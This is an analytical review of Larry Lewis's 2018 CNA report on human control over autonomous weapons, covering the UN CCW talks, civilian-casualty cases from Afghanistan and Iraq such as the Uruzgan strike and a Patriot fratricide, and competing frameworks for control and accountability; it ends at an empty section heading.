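# Larry Lewis's "Redefining Human Control": battlefield lessons for autonomous weapons

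## The report and the debate it entered

*Redefining Human Control: Lessons from the Battlefield for Autonomous Weapons* is a 44-page report by the American defence analyst Larry Lewis on the control people should keep over weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. CNA, a not-for-profit US research organisation that analyses military operations, published it in March 2018. By then, diplomats in Geneva had been discussing such weapons for four years, and many hoped to protect civilians by keeping a person in charge of the final decision to fire, which Lewis calls the "trigger-pull decision". Drawing on US operations in Afghanistan and Iraq, he argued that people get that decision wrong too often to rely on it so heavily. He urged the diplomats to look for human control across the whole process of choosing and attacking targets, and to shift the focus of the talks from human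 control to preventing mistaken attacks.

Before working on autonomous weapons, Lewis studied civilian casualties and friendly fire for the US military at CNA. He holds a doctorate in quantum chemistry and had been at CNA for more than 20 years by 2018. According to his CNA biography, he also served as the State Department's senior adviser on civilian harm, and in that post he wrote the 2016 Executive Order on civilian casualties and sat on the US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. He founded CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence, which CNA launched in October 2017, five months before the report came out.

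Few outsiders knew the casualty record as well as Lewis did. But readers have to rely on him for much of it, because he wrote or co-wrote eight of the 24 works in the bibliography. CNA did the work under a US government contract, and the report carries a notice that the opinions are Lewis's and not necessarily those of CNA or the Navy.

Lewis opens with incidents in which soldiers mistook civilians or friendly troops for the enemy, then describes how US and allied forces changed their procedures to reduce such mistakes. He derives a wider idea of human control from those changes. The last chapter covers other matters, including the setting in which a force uses a weapon, a comparison with self-driving cars and a moral case for autonomy. Lewis then makes recommendations to states.

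### Autonomous weapons, the CCW and the law of war

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is, roughly, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. States have never agreed on a definition. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records some delegations describing a system that keeps learning after launch, and others describing a system beyond all human control once active. Delegations also disagreed about whether such weapons already existed. Air defences contribute to the disagreement because systems such as the US Patriot already have autonomous functions that help to hit incoming missiles faster than a human gunner could.

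The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty through which states ban or restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in informal meetings in 2014, and in 2016 set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to examine them in detail. Despite its name, the group is open to any interested state, as well as UN agencies, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and registered campaign groups. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counted 84 states at the April 2018 session. By then, 26 countries supported a ban, although China wanted to prohibit only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States refused to negotiate new law. The group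 works by consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, reported that the talks ended in November 2026 with a pledge of further talks.

The states all argued in terms of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, whatever they thought of a new treaty. Broadly, IHL requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target, choosing means of attack that spare civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be wrong. Much of this law is set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that also requires legal reviews of new weapons.

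Lewis points out that the law counts only intentional acts and serious negligence as war crimes, so a soldier who honestly mistakes a farmer for a gunman may kill him without committing one. He therefore considers compliance with IHL "necessary but not sufficient", because a weapon could meet the legal standard and still kill people whom nobody meant to kill.

### The quarrel over words

By 2018 the delegations broadly agreed that people must keep some hold over the use of force, and much of the argument was about what to call it. Human Rights Watch (2018) observed during the April session that most spoke of "human control", while a few preferred "intervention" or "judgment" and some added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate". The chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, listed the candidate words in columns, with four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns that could be combined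 into 192 different phrases.

Two of the phrases stood for real positions. The British campaign group Article 36 coined "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and Human Rights Watch thought "meaningful" was the strongest wording available. In its background paper *Key elements of meaningful human control*, Article 36 (2016) admitted that the adjective was vague but said that any substitute would be too. The word was meant to mark a threshold that states still had to define. Article 36 preferred it to "appropriate", which it found too dependent on context, and to "effective", which it considered "outcome driven" rather than based on a principle. Two years later, Lewis called for the emphasis on outcomes that Article 36 had tried to avoid.

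The United States spoke instead of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase from a 2012 Pentagon directive. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the August session of the GGE, explains the choice. The level must be "appropriate" because no single level of human involvement suits every weapon and setting. The paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator who reflexively approves whatever the machine recommends controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment, whereas automation that takes over routine tasks can leave the operator more time to think. The US delegation concluded that control should not be "an end in itself", and it made reducing "unintended engagements" one of its main priorities. That term covers accidental attacks on civilians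 and friendly forces, much as Lewis's "inadvertent engagements" does. The directive predates his report by more than five years, so he did not invent this framing, and on this point his view was close to that of the government he had represented.

### The view Lewis opposes

Lewis says his opponents think adequate control means that a human must pull the trigger, "or otherwise activate the weapon system for a particular engagement". He says they treat a human in the loop, a person who must approve an attack before the weapon carries it out, as a panacea. As evidence, he quotes a 2016 paper by Article 36: "systems operating outside of that [form of control] should not be considered acceptable". Lewis added the bracketed words, which in his sentence refer to pulling the trigger.

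In the original they point to something else. Article 36 was proposing that states recognise that "certain forms of human control" are necessary over the use of force, and that systems outside those forms are unacceptable. Which forms, the group left for states to work out. It had also ruled out the bare trigger pull a few pages earlier. One of its two starting premises was that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any real sense. (The other was that a machine applying force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable.)

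Article 36 wanted something much broader. It named four elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings; timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene; and accountability for the commander and for the people who make and maintain the system. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a companion paper for the same UN meeting, Roff and Moyes (2016) arranged these elements in time. They wrote that control begins before a war, in design, purchasing and training, continues during attacks, and ends with holding people to account afterwards.

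Still, Lewis was arguing against a view that others did hold. Roff and Moyes insisted that control during attacks must reach the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone has to make a legal judgment. They held that orders from a commander at the operational or strategic level were not enough, and that a weapon must not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to.

Their reason was that IHL requires people to judge each attack but never says how large "an attack" may be. Article 36 gave the example of a weapon sent against a group of fighting vehicles. If the vehicles are in a small area that the commander knows, one judgment can reasonably cover them all. But as the same vehicles spread over a larger area, the commander knows less about what else is there, until the judgment becomes meaningless. Armies with autonomous weapons would be tempted to define "an attack"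 this broadly, and the demand for control over individual attacks was meant to restrain them.

Others came closer to the position Lewis describes. For Human Rights Watch (2016), meaningful human control meant control over the selection and engagement of targets. Lewis also reports, from correspondence with Neil Davison of the ICRC, that the organisation thought human control would probably still be necessary at the last step, with a person either pulling the trigger or able to countermand the attack. So the narrow view had some support, though Lewis chose a poor example of it. The real disagreement is over whether care taken earlier can replace a human judgment about each attack. Article 36 and its allies thought earlier care could support such a judgment but never replace it, while Lewis leaves open how far it could.

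### A modest claim and a strong one

Lewis's first recommendation makes two claims of different strength. He asks the CCW to focus on reducing inadvertent engagements, which is an outcome, rather than on "process considerations" such as human control. In a sub-point, he asks states to treat human control as a set of functions spread over the targeting process. He cites US Air Force doctrine, which lists these functions as planning, direction, prioritisation, synchronisation, integration and deconfliction (keeping friendly forces out of each other's way).

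The report's more modest claim, that planners and intelligence analysts also exercise control, doesn't depend on the rest of its argument. A campaigner for a treaty could accept it and write the duties of planners and analysts into the treaty. Roff and Moyes had already made part of this case.

The strong claim, that outcomes should replace human control as the main concern, also assumes that people want human control chiefly because they expect it to prevent mistakes. Lewis calls civilian casualties the "predominant concern" in the talks, and cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who told a British parliamentary group that much of the debate had centred on the deaths of non-combatants. That was probably true, but the debate also included other arguments for human control. Human Rights Watch argued in April 2018 that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a life, so letting one decide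 whether to kill undermines the victim's dignity. It also argued that human control makes it possible to hold somebody responsible for unlawful harm. The ICRC (2018) gave ethical as well as legal grounds for keeping control. A lower error rate would not answer these arguments. Lewis says that he will not try to settle the moral question, but diplomats who accepted his strong claim would have to treat that question as less important than the number of casualties.

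He does not propose to do without people. Human judgment, he writes, "remains essential for autonomous weapons".

### The targeting cycle and the weapon life cycle

Lewis places his wider form of human control in the targeting cycle, the military process that runs from setting aims and choosing targets, through planning and attack, to assessing the results. Forces repeat this cycle throughout a war, whatever weapons they use. It is easy to confuse with the weapon life cycle, which is the history of the weapon itself. Gill's summary divides the life cycle into research and development; testing and review; deployment, command and control; and use, including the option to abort. Some delegations wanted to add national policy at the start and an evaluation at the end.

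The weapon life cycle and the targeting cycle overlap when someone uses the weapon, but they require different work by different people. Engineers test target-recognition software in a laboratory as part of the life cycle, while analysts in the targeting cycle may watch a valley for a week to learn what its farmers normally do, which the manufacturer could not do for them. A state might therefore test a weapon thoroughly and still use it against the wrong convoy.

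Lewis presents the ICRC's three stages of control (development and testing, activation, and independent operation) as a "slightly broader" framework than one focused on the trigger pull, and the Dutch researcher Merel Ekelhof's targeting framework as broader still. By his own account, however, Ekelhof's framework covers activation and operation and adds steps from NATO's targeting doctrine. It leaves out development and testing, which Lewis returns to later as part of a "safety net" of overlapping safeguards.

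CNA's news release of 10 April 2018 added to the confusion. It describes a growing consensus in the CCW for "human control over the targeting process" and reports that Lewis finds this "too narrow". In the report, Lewis finds a concern with the final decision alone too narrow, and he proposes human control over the targeting process as the remedy.

### The launch in Geneva

On the day of that release, Lewis put his case to diplomats at a GGE side event, "The Human-Machine Relationship: Lessons from Military Doctrine and Operations". The formal debate on the human element in the use of force began the next morning. According to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018), Ekelhof, then a doctoral researcher at VU University Amsterdam, moderated and explained NATO's six-phase cycle for deliberate targeting. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew King, a specialist in air and space law at US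 Air Force headquarters, covered the law. He said a force first validates a target, checking that it is lawful and that somebody has the authority to strike it, and estimates the likely collateral damage. All the speakers said their views were their own.

Lewis told the audience about two failures his report examines: a Patriot battery's downing of a friendly aircraft and an American strike on a convoy of Afghan civilians. The panel then took the diplomats through imaginary missions with autonomous weapons so they could feel how hard the decisions were. According to CNA's release on the event (2018), Lewis thought a ban would be a mistake, saying, "You can actually create better humanitarian outcomes with AI."

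On 11 April Human Rights Watch told the GGE that nearly all states now agreed that humans must keep control over the use of force, and that this gave them a basis for opening negotiations in 2019. After four years of talks, this was the closest the delegations had come to common ground, so Lewis was asking a lot when he proposed making something else their main concern.

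## What the battlefield evidence shows

Lewis's evidence comes mainly from US operations in Iraq in 2003 and in Afghanistan over the following decade. The US military published only the executive summaries of the two most important studies, so outsiders can check just part of his case.

### Mistaken identity

Lewis's 2018 report for CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, in which soldiers aim at civilians they believe to be the enemy. Often the soldiers believed they were defending themselves against someone whose behaviour looked hostile. Lewis had already called misidentification the primary cause in Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper for the US Joint Staff. Civilian deaths in war are often assumed to be collateral damage, in which soldiers aim at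 a real enemy and also hit bystanders.

On 15 May 2011, for example, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four other people, all aged between six and 17. They had been using metal sickles to cut grass for their animals, and their headscarves to carry it.

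Soldiers also misidentify their own side. In Iraq in 2003, fratricide accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 per cent. Most of that small total came from a single event on 23 March when, by Lewis's account, American A-10 pilots killed at least ten Marines at Nasiriyah after hearing that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. Five days later, near Basra, two A-10 pilots noticed something orange on a line of vehicles and wondered whether it was a panel marking the vehicles as friendly. They asked their controller, who told them that friendly forces were well clear of the area. Reassured, they decided that the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier.

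Lewis concludes from such cases that putting a human into the decision "does not guarantee a good outcome". The cases are enough to establish that, but not to measure how reliable the human is. The "about half" figure is a share of the casualties, not an error rate, and Lewis picked his examples because they went wrong. When a soldier decides that a man with a shovel is only a farmer and holds fire, there is no casualty to investigate. The Joint Civilian Casualty Study, the 2010 review by Lewis and Sarah Sewall of Harvard, has the same gap. Lewis cites it as evidence that misidentification was the primary cause. According to a passage by Lewis in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, the study covered all potential civilian casualty incidents over several years. That is a much better sample than a few notorious cases, but it still leaves out the occasions when human restraint prevented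 an incident.

### The Uruzgan strike

The best-documented of Lewis's cases is an American attack on a convoy of civilians in Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010. (CNA's news release of April 2018 misdates it to 2003.) Lewis (2014), in *Improving Lethal Action*, reconstructs it from the military's investigation. A US Special Forces team and Afghan troops had flown in during the night and were waiting for daylight to begin a search when they received intelligence that the enemy was going to attack. The crew of a Predator drone spotted two SUVs driving towards them, and a pickup truck joined later. The crew followed the vehicles for about three and a half hours. In that time the vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 km from the team.

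The drone's crew were at an air base in Nevada. Analysts trained to interpret its video were at a base in Florida and typed what they saw into a chat channel. The crew and the ground team's headquarters in Kandahar could read the chat, but the ground team could not, so it depended on what the crew told it by radio.

The geographer Derek Gregory follows these messages minute by minute in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. At 5.34 a.m. the analysts reported a possible weapon, and the pilot passed this on at once. At 5.36 they reported at least one child. The crew didn't believe it. "I don't think they have kids out at this hour," said the sensor operator, who controlled the camera, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. At 5.38 the analysts reported two children. The pilot then told the team's air controller about a possible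 rifle and "two possible children".

Lewis doesn't mention that radio call. He wrote in 2018 that the ground forces didn't know the analysts had reported children, but the transcript shows that they received a weakened version of the warning. The crew then undid that warning. Three minutes later, without consulting the analysts, the pilot reported a possible use of human shields. When the analysts identified an adolescent, the sensor operator remarked that "teenagers can fight". The crew spoke of teenagers and later of "military-aged males". According to Lewis, the information that brought in the helicopters mentioned weapons and men of fighting age but no children. The crew also said that the vehicles might be flanking the team, although the analysts thought the vehicles were leaving the area.

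The call for helicopters became distorted too. The ground commander had asked for them as a precaution, using the informal label "AirTIC". Further along the chain this became "TIC", or troops in contact, which means that soldiers are exchanging fire with the enemy. So the helicopter crews set off for what they thought was a live battle. In Kandahar, the officer on night duty had been in the post for three weeks and saw no need to wake a superior. Gregory writes in *Playing a blinder* that a military lawyer began watching the video at a late stage, and that the helicopters could have stopped the vehicles to find out what they were doing, but the attack came before anyone could try this.

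The ground commander was seven miles from the vehicles and could not see them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Two helicopters fired missiles and then rockets. When the pilots saw people running from the vehicles in the brightly coloured clothing typical of Afghan women, they stopped firing and radioed that there might be civilian casualties. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured.

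Lewis lists the Uruzgan attack among his examples of fallible judgment in the decision to engage, but most of the errors happened earlier and far from the people who fired. Investigators found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. This supports Lewis's modest claim that control depends on many people besides the one who pulls the trigger, but it is poor evidence that the last person is the weak point. The helicopter pilots recognised the mistake and stopped the attack when they could see the passengers for themselves, though by then it was too late for most of the victims.

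*The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) studies the same transcripts that Article 36 published, but its reading is less favourable to Lewis. Holder argues that the personnel had already settled on a strike and then looked for what the rules required: weapons, men of fighting age, and a movement that they could describe as flanking. They never seriously considered that the passengers might not be insurgents, though they did not knowingly target civilians. If Holder is right, spreading control over more people helps only when some of them are looking for reasons not to attack. Holder admits that a single case cannot show how common this behaviour is, but points out that the military's investigators mostly treated it as normal practice.

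### The reforms after Bala Balouk

In 2007 and 2008, commanders of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, tried to reduce civilian casualties by issuing "tactical directives" on the use of force, with little effect. On 4 May 2009, US aircraft supporting a battle against the Taliban in Bala Balouk district killed at least 26 civilians, by American estimates. U.S. Central Command (2009) conceded that it would never know the exact toll. ISAF's new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, then made protecting the population a priority.

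Many of the changes came at the planning stage. Planners began to consider more carefully what might endanger civilians in a particular operation and to prepare alternatives. For instance, they might put snipers in key positions beforehand so that troops had less need of artillery or bombs if fighting broke out.

Commanders also gave more weight to pattern-of-life analysis, which uses surveillance and other intelligence to learn how people in an area usually behave. When someone later does something that looks suspicious, analysts can check whether it is unusual for that place. A man digging beside a road may look like a bomber to a pilot who has just arrived, but not to an analyst who knows the local routine.

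According to Lewis, ISAF caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent harm to its missions and no increase in its own casualties. He calls this a "win-win" and thinks a key reason was that operators had fewer decisions to make under immediate pressure.

The published evidence for this is thin. The 2013 paper he cites states the "win-win" result in one sentence, without figures. In the same paper, Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis acknowledges that reliable casualty numbers were available only from 2009, the eighth year of the war, so there is no sound baseline from before the reforms. Type Investigations' journalistic account, *America's Afghan Victims* (2013), was more critical of the records, calling ISAF's tracking "woefully incomplete". Shortland, Sari and Nader (2017), in *Recounting the Dead*, still noted a lack of data-driven analysis beyond annual reports, and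 their study begins in 2010, after the reforms had started.

A falling casualty total can also mislead, as Lewis warned in 2014. He criticised ISAF for announcing progress whenever its yearly total fell, without allowing for the number of operations. In his example, casualties fall by 10 per cent while operations fall by 50 per cent, so the average operation causes 1.8 times as many casualties (0.9 ÷ 0.5). His stronger evidence is that the average number of casualties per incident dropped significantly after the guidance improved, which fewer operations alone would not explain.

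It is also hard to tell which of the changes worked. In 2014 Lewis wrote that McChrystal's directive was not substantively different from earlier ones, and that its effect depended on how heavily commanders emphasised it. He credited the biggest improvement to a 2010 directive from McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, which corrected a flaw that the Joint Civilian Casualty Study had found. The flaw is classified. The 2013 paper credits leadership, training and better tracking of casualties. Fewer decisions in the heat of the moment would be a plausible explanation, but the paper doesn't mention it and Lewis has not published a test of it.

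Mistakes continued after McChrystal's reforms began. They include all three civilian incidents that Lewis describes in his 2018 report: Uruzgan, Kunar, and a sniper's killing of a farmer in February 2010. In September 2012 a US plane bombed a group of women collecting firewood in Laghman province, killing seven women and girls, according to Amnesty International's *Left in the Dark* (2016). The improvements also did not last everywhere. In the 2018 report, Lewis praises the early campaign against Islamic State for using the lessons of Afghanistan from the first day. A year later he said of Mosul and Raqqa that "the risk to civilians grew and grew", with no adjustments, in a remark quoted on CNA's *Larry Lewis* page.

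For an argument about autonomous weapons, the biggest limitation of this evidence is that people made the final decision throughout. The Afghan experience supports adding control at earlier stages, but it offers no evidence for removing human control at the last one, because ISAF never tried the earlier safeguards without it. Some of ISAF's measures were even meant to improve the final decision. Soldiers learned "tactical patience", which means waiting for a clearer picture when it is safe to do so. Long-range optics helped them tell a tool from a gun, and warning devices gave them more time to judge whether someone was a threat.

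### Drones and crewed aircraft

Lewis found that in Afghanistan the rate of civilian casualty incidents for drones was ten times that for crewed aircraft, even though drones carry high-resolution cameras and weapons designed to limit collateral damage, and admirers have called their strikes "surgical". The analysis covered air engagements from mid-2010 to mid-2011, according to a press release reproduced in Law in Action's *Civilian Deaths from Drone Strikes*.

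Lewis explained to Gregory that an "engagement" is a use of force against a target and an "incident" is an engagement that causes civilian casualties, so the rate is the share of engagements that caused civilian casualties. Drones and crewed aircraft caused about the same number of civilian casualties per incident.

The finding also does not mean that drones harmed more people in total. Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013) puts their share of all weapon releases in that period at 5 to 6 per cent. If drones also carried out 5 per cent of the engagements, then at ten times the rate they would have caused 50 incidents for every 95 involving crewed aircraft, or about a third of the total. The Guardian nevertheless reported that drones had caused ten times more civilian casualties.

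Lewis blames the way forces used drones, not the aircraft. In 2014 he listed insufficient training for operators and analysts, poor communication between people in different places, and a lack of awareness of what lay around the target. The drones' small weapons made the last problem worse because they did not always kill the target at first, so the crew fired again, sometimes when civilians had come to help the wounded. In 2018 he added that forces had become complacent because drones seemed precise, and had adopted inadequate procedures as a result.

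This may well be right, but the public summary doesn't give the number of engagements or incidents behind the ratio. If drones had only a handful of incidents, one or two more or fewer would change the ratio considerably. The summary also leaves out the mix of missions. Drones and jets may have attacked different targets in different conditions, which would explain part of the gap. Gregory also noted that drones often find targets for other aircraft to attack, which complicates the comparison. This happened at Uruzgan, outside the sample period, where a drone crew supplied the bad information and crewed helicopters fired.

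A footnote in Lewis's 2018 report limits the figure to "that time period and operational context", and he told Gregory that he would not necessarily expect the same rate elsewhere. He did expect the underlying risks to persist unless forces dealt with them. Human operators controlled the weapons in both groups, so the comparison can show that the surrounding process matters, but not what happens when no human makes the final decision.

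Later figures also suggest that drone strikes are more likely to kill civilians than other operations. In data from press reports on Yemen up to mid-2014, Lewis found that 19 of 69 confirmed drone strikes had killed civilians (27.5 per cent), against eight of 107 other operations (7.5 per cent). He called this tentative, partly because the "other" group might include unconfirmed drone strikes. The Council on Foreign Relations later estimated that drone strikes were roughly thirty times more likely to kill a civilian than strikes by crewed aircraft, but its estimate combined figures from different wars and sources.

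The record in Pakistan is a better test of Lewis's explanation, because observers believe all the US strikes there came from drones. In the press-based data, the share of strikes that killed civilians fell from 2009 onwards and reached zero in 2013. The type of aircraft stayed the same, so something else must have changed, as Lewis would expect. But the number of strikes also fell over those years, and the public data cannot show whether the US had improved its procedures or was choosing easier targets.

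## Human control across the targeting process

Lewis concludes from the Afghan reforms that people can control an attack long before anyone fires. He compares three accounts of where that control lies, from the ICRC, Ekelhof and US military doctrine.

### Three accounts of control

The ICRC's three stages for a weapon are development and testing, activation, and operation. According to Lewis's report for CNA, the ICRC argues that people can control the weapon at every stage to comply with IHL, and can decide in advance how much freedom it will have during operation. Lewis quotes a 2017 ICRC statement to the GGE that lists limits on a weapon's tasks, targets, surroundings, operating time and movement, along with human supervision and the ability to intervene.

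Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, starts from the military operation instead of the weapon. She joined targeting courses and exercises and spoke to more than fifty military practitioners, because she thought that doctrine alone would not show how forces choose their targets. NATO doctrine sets out the work as a cycle of six phases. Before the cycle starts, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political decision-making body, sets the aims of the campaign and approves broad categories of target, such as air defences or supply depots. Then:

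1. The commander turns the political aims into military objectives and tasks.
2. Staff analyse possible targets, check the intelligence and the law, and rank the targets they nominate.
3. Specialists match each target with a suitable means, which need not be lethal, and estimate the collateral damage.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units.
5. The units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
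6. Staff assess the results and feed them into the next round.

In practice the phases overlap. Most arguments about autonomous weapons concern phase 5, when somebody first uses a weapon, but Ekelhof argues that much of the real target selection happens in phase 2. She gives the example of an oil refinery, where striking the wrong point may cause a fire that endangers people nearby and damages the refinery beyond repair. Finding the right point takes specialists and possibly months of study, and a pilot can't redo that work in the air. A Pentagon intelligence specialist told her that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. Ekelhof doesn't vouch for the figure, and the specialist was estimating the importance of their own branch.

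Lewis takes his six control functions from a 2007 US Air Force manual. They are types of work, from planning to deconfliction, with no fixed timing. The US armed services disagree about who should perform them. Some Army publications favour the lowest tactical unit, while the Air Force prefers a central commander. Lewis reports that the best practice was a compromise at brigade or battalion level, with support from higher levels. He says that someone performs all six functions under any arrangement.

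The list is a useful reminder of how many people shape an attack. But it describes how a commander runs a force, and none of the six functions is specifically about checking that a target is what it seems to be. Deconfliction, for example, protects friendly forces but not a farmer with a shovel who is mistaken for a fighter.

### The Patriot shoot-down

Lewis compares the accounts by applying them to a fratricide during the invasion of Iraq, a case he had studied for CNA in 2005. Patriot batteries had moved north into central Iraq to protect advancing US troops, who faced explicit threats of chemical attack. Planners placed one battalion in the Karbala Gap. They decided not to establish return corridors, the agreed routes where air defenders expect friendly aircraft on their way home.

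On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18C fighters were flying south after a bombing mission over Baghdad, trying to avoid Iraqi missile sites. An E-3C early-warning aircraft tracked them and reported them as friendly. A Patriot missile system tracked them too, but nobody matched its tracks with those from the E-3C, so it still listed the fighters as unknown. It then misclassified the leading fighter as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area it was defending. The operator ordered the firing units to switch to operate mode, and a few seconds later the system fired automatically. The missile destroyed the fighter and killed the pilot.

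Each of these steps was a chance to prevent the death, and the three accounts cover different ones:

| Step | ICRC's stages | NATO's cycle (Ekelhof) | US control functions (Lewis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners site the battalion in the Karbala Gap | Not covered | Mission planning | Planning |
| Planners set no return corridors | Not covered | Deconfliction in phase 2 | Deconfliction |
| Nobody matches the radar tracks | Not covered | Execution | Integration |
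| The system takes the fighter for a missile | Development and testing | Execution, but not the design fault | Not covered |
| The operator orders operate mode | Activation | Execution | Direction |
| The system fires | Operation | Execution | Not covered after the order |

Lewis assigns the switch and the launch to the ICRC's stages, and calls the siting and the missing corridors planning decisions. The other entries are inferences from the definitions. NATO's cycle fits only by analogy, because Ekelhof leaves out self-defence systems such as Patriot, which engage targets without an elaborate targeting process. Lewis therefore illustrates the wider view with a weapon that Ekelhof excluded, although she thought the investigations into the shoot-down were still relevant to newer technology.

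Besides the planning decisions, Lewis's list of missed opportunities includes the E-3C's failure to help build a common picture of the airspace, the Patriot operators' inattention, and their failure to consult a higher command that might have known more. The list omits the misclassification, even though this error turned an unknown aircraft into a target. Lewis doesn't explain what caused the error, so it is hard to say whether better testing would have exposed the fault. Testing was still the obvious way to look for it, and a framework built only on the targeting process leaves testing out.

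The case also supports a careful final check. Information identifying the fighters as friendly was available, but the operator had not been monitoring it and did not examine the track before giving the order. If the operator had looked, the pilot might well have lived, despite all the earlier mistakes. The launch came seconds after the order, which left little time to countermand it. Lewis blames the operators' inattention on training and doctrine that did not emphasise these tasks. If he is right, better training and doctrine would have worked by improving the last human decision, much as "tactical patience" did in Afghanistan.

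Lewis points out that the Patriot's functions were "automated, not autonomous". The system applied criteria that people had set and did not determine how to pursue a goal. The shoot-down is therefore good evidence of how people and fast machines can fail together, but not of how a force would supervise a weapon whose behaviour changes as it learns.

### Software that informs targeting without firing

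Human control across the whole targeting process also involves software that helps people choose targets but does not fire weapons. Lewis asks states to discuss this software along with autonomous weapons. His example is Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that uses AI to help identify targets in drone video.

Ekelhof explains that the Pentagon wanted Maven because it had more drone footage than its staff could analyse. A person who never slept would have needed 24 years to watch the footage from 2008 alone. Almost a decade later, one drone's video still kept at least three technicians busy, and staff could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the data. Analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on routine work such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets. Maven's first task was to automate some of this work in the campaign against Islamic State. Another American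 project aimed to automate pattern-of-life analysis by teaching a program what normal activity around mobile missile launchers looks like, so that it could alert analysts when a launcher became threatening.

Such programs can influence an attack well before anyone considers firing. They filter the images an analyst sees, and may label an object as a weapon or a person as a combatant. Ekelhof expected that they might later suggest specific targets. A commander who approves the attack then relies on the information the software has selected. At Uruzgan, the drone crew did this filtering.

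Lewis worries that people will trust the computer too readily. The Patriot case comes closest to showing this, because the system misidentified the fighter as a missile and the operator acted without checking. But Lewis attributes that lapse to poor training and does not establish that the operator trusted the machine too much. He also cites the complacency that he thinks drones encouraged, and accidents in which Tesla drivers left all the driving to Autopilot. These examples make the danger plausible, but they don't measure how often analysts accept a wrong label from targeting software. Ekelhof adds that people might also mistrust a system and ignore a correct warning.

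Neither of them wants armies to give up the software. Lewis says forces should use it only in the conditions its makers designed it for, and should train operators to know its limits. He also says software can identify a supersonic missile skimming the sea faster than a person could. He suggests machine learning could help planners anticipate indirect harm, such as that from a coalition airstrike on a bridge in Raqqa. The strike reportedly killed no civilians, but it broke the city's main water pipe and left an estimated 200,000 people without a safe alternative. Lewis gives no example of a system that has anticipated such harm.

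### Who answers for an attack

If control is spread over many people, it may be hard to find one who is accountable for a particular attack. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the GGE that accountability was one reason to keep humans in control of individual attacks, arguing that it would be legally difficult, and often unfair, to hold a person responsible for an autonomous weapon's unforeseeable actions. The objection also applies to Lewis's proposal, although Human Rights Watch was not replying to him. After the Patriot shoot-down, the planners, the E-3C crew, the people who designed the training and the operator could each have pointed to someone else's mistake.

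Ekelhof concedes that when people and software work in a long chain, each decision limits the ones that follow, and responsibility may shift towards senior officers or the software's developers. She warns that forces could lack accountability if they don't think about these effects before introducing the technology.

Her account of NATO's cycle also contains a reply. Many people help to develop a target, but the commander hears from legal and other advisers and then decides whether it goes on the list for attack. Lewis could add that a human at the trigger doesn't guarantee accountability either, because the law does not treat an honest mistake as a war crime. Looking at the whole process can also bring more people to account. An inquiry into Uruzgan that examined only the helicopter pilots would have missed the drone crew.

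This reply is convincing when a commander has approved a particular target, but less so when a weapon finds its own target after launch, because nobody has judged that target individually. Much then depends on how large an area the weapon can search. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) describes an anti-tank artillery weapon that had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. A human selects the target area, and the warhead releases two munitions, each with sensors that can scan an area 200 metres across. If they find no target, the warhead self-destructs. Nobody can recall the munitions after release, but the person who chose such a small area can reasonably answer for what happens there. That would be much harder for someone who sent a weapon to search a whole province for a week.

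Some writers would move control earlier still. A post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, argues that an autonomous weapon runs on software that people wrote, so the software is a form of human control. On this view, control is meaningful if it ensures that the operation follows the commander's intent and the law, whether or not anyone supervises the weapon. This describes fairly how a machine works, but it makes the accountability problem worse. A programmer who defines what a tank looks like has not considered whether it is lawful to fire at a particular tank next to a particular house. The post accepts that states may require some human involvement for other reasons, such as the dignity of the victims, as long as they don't confuse it with control.

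### The UN talks from 2018 to 2026

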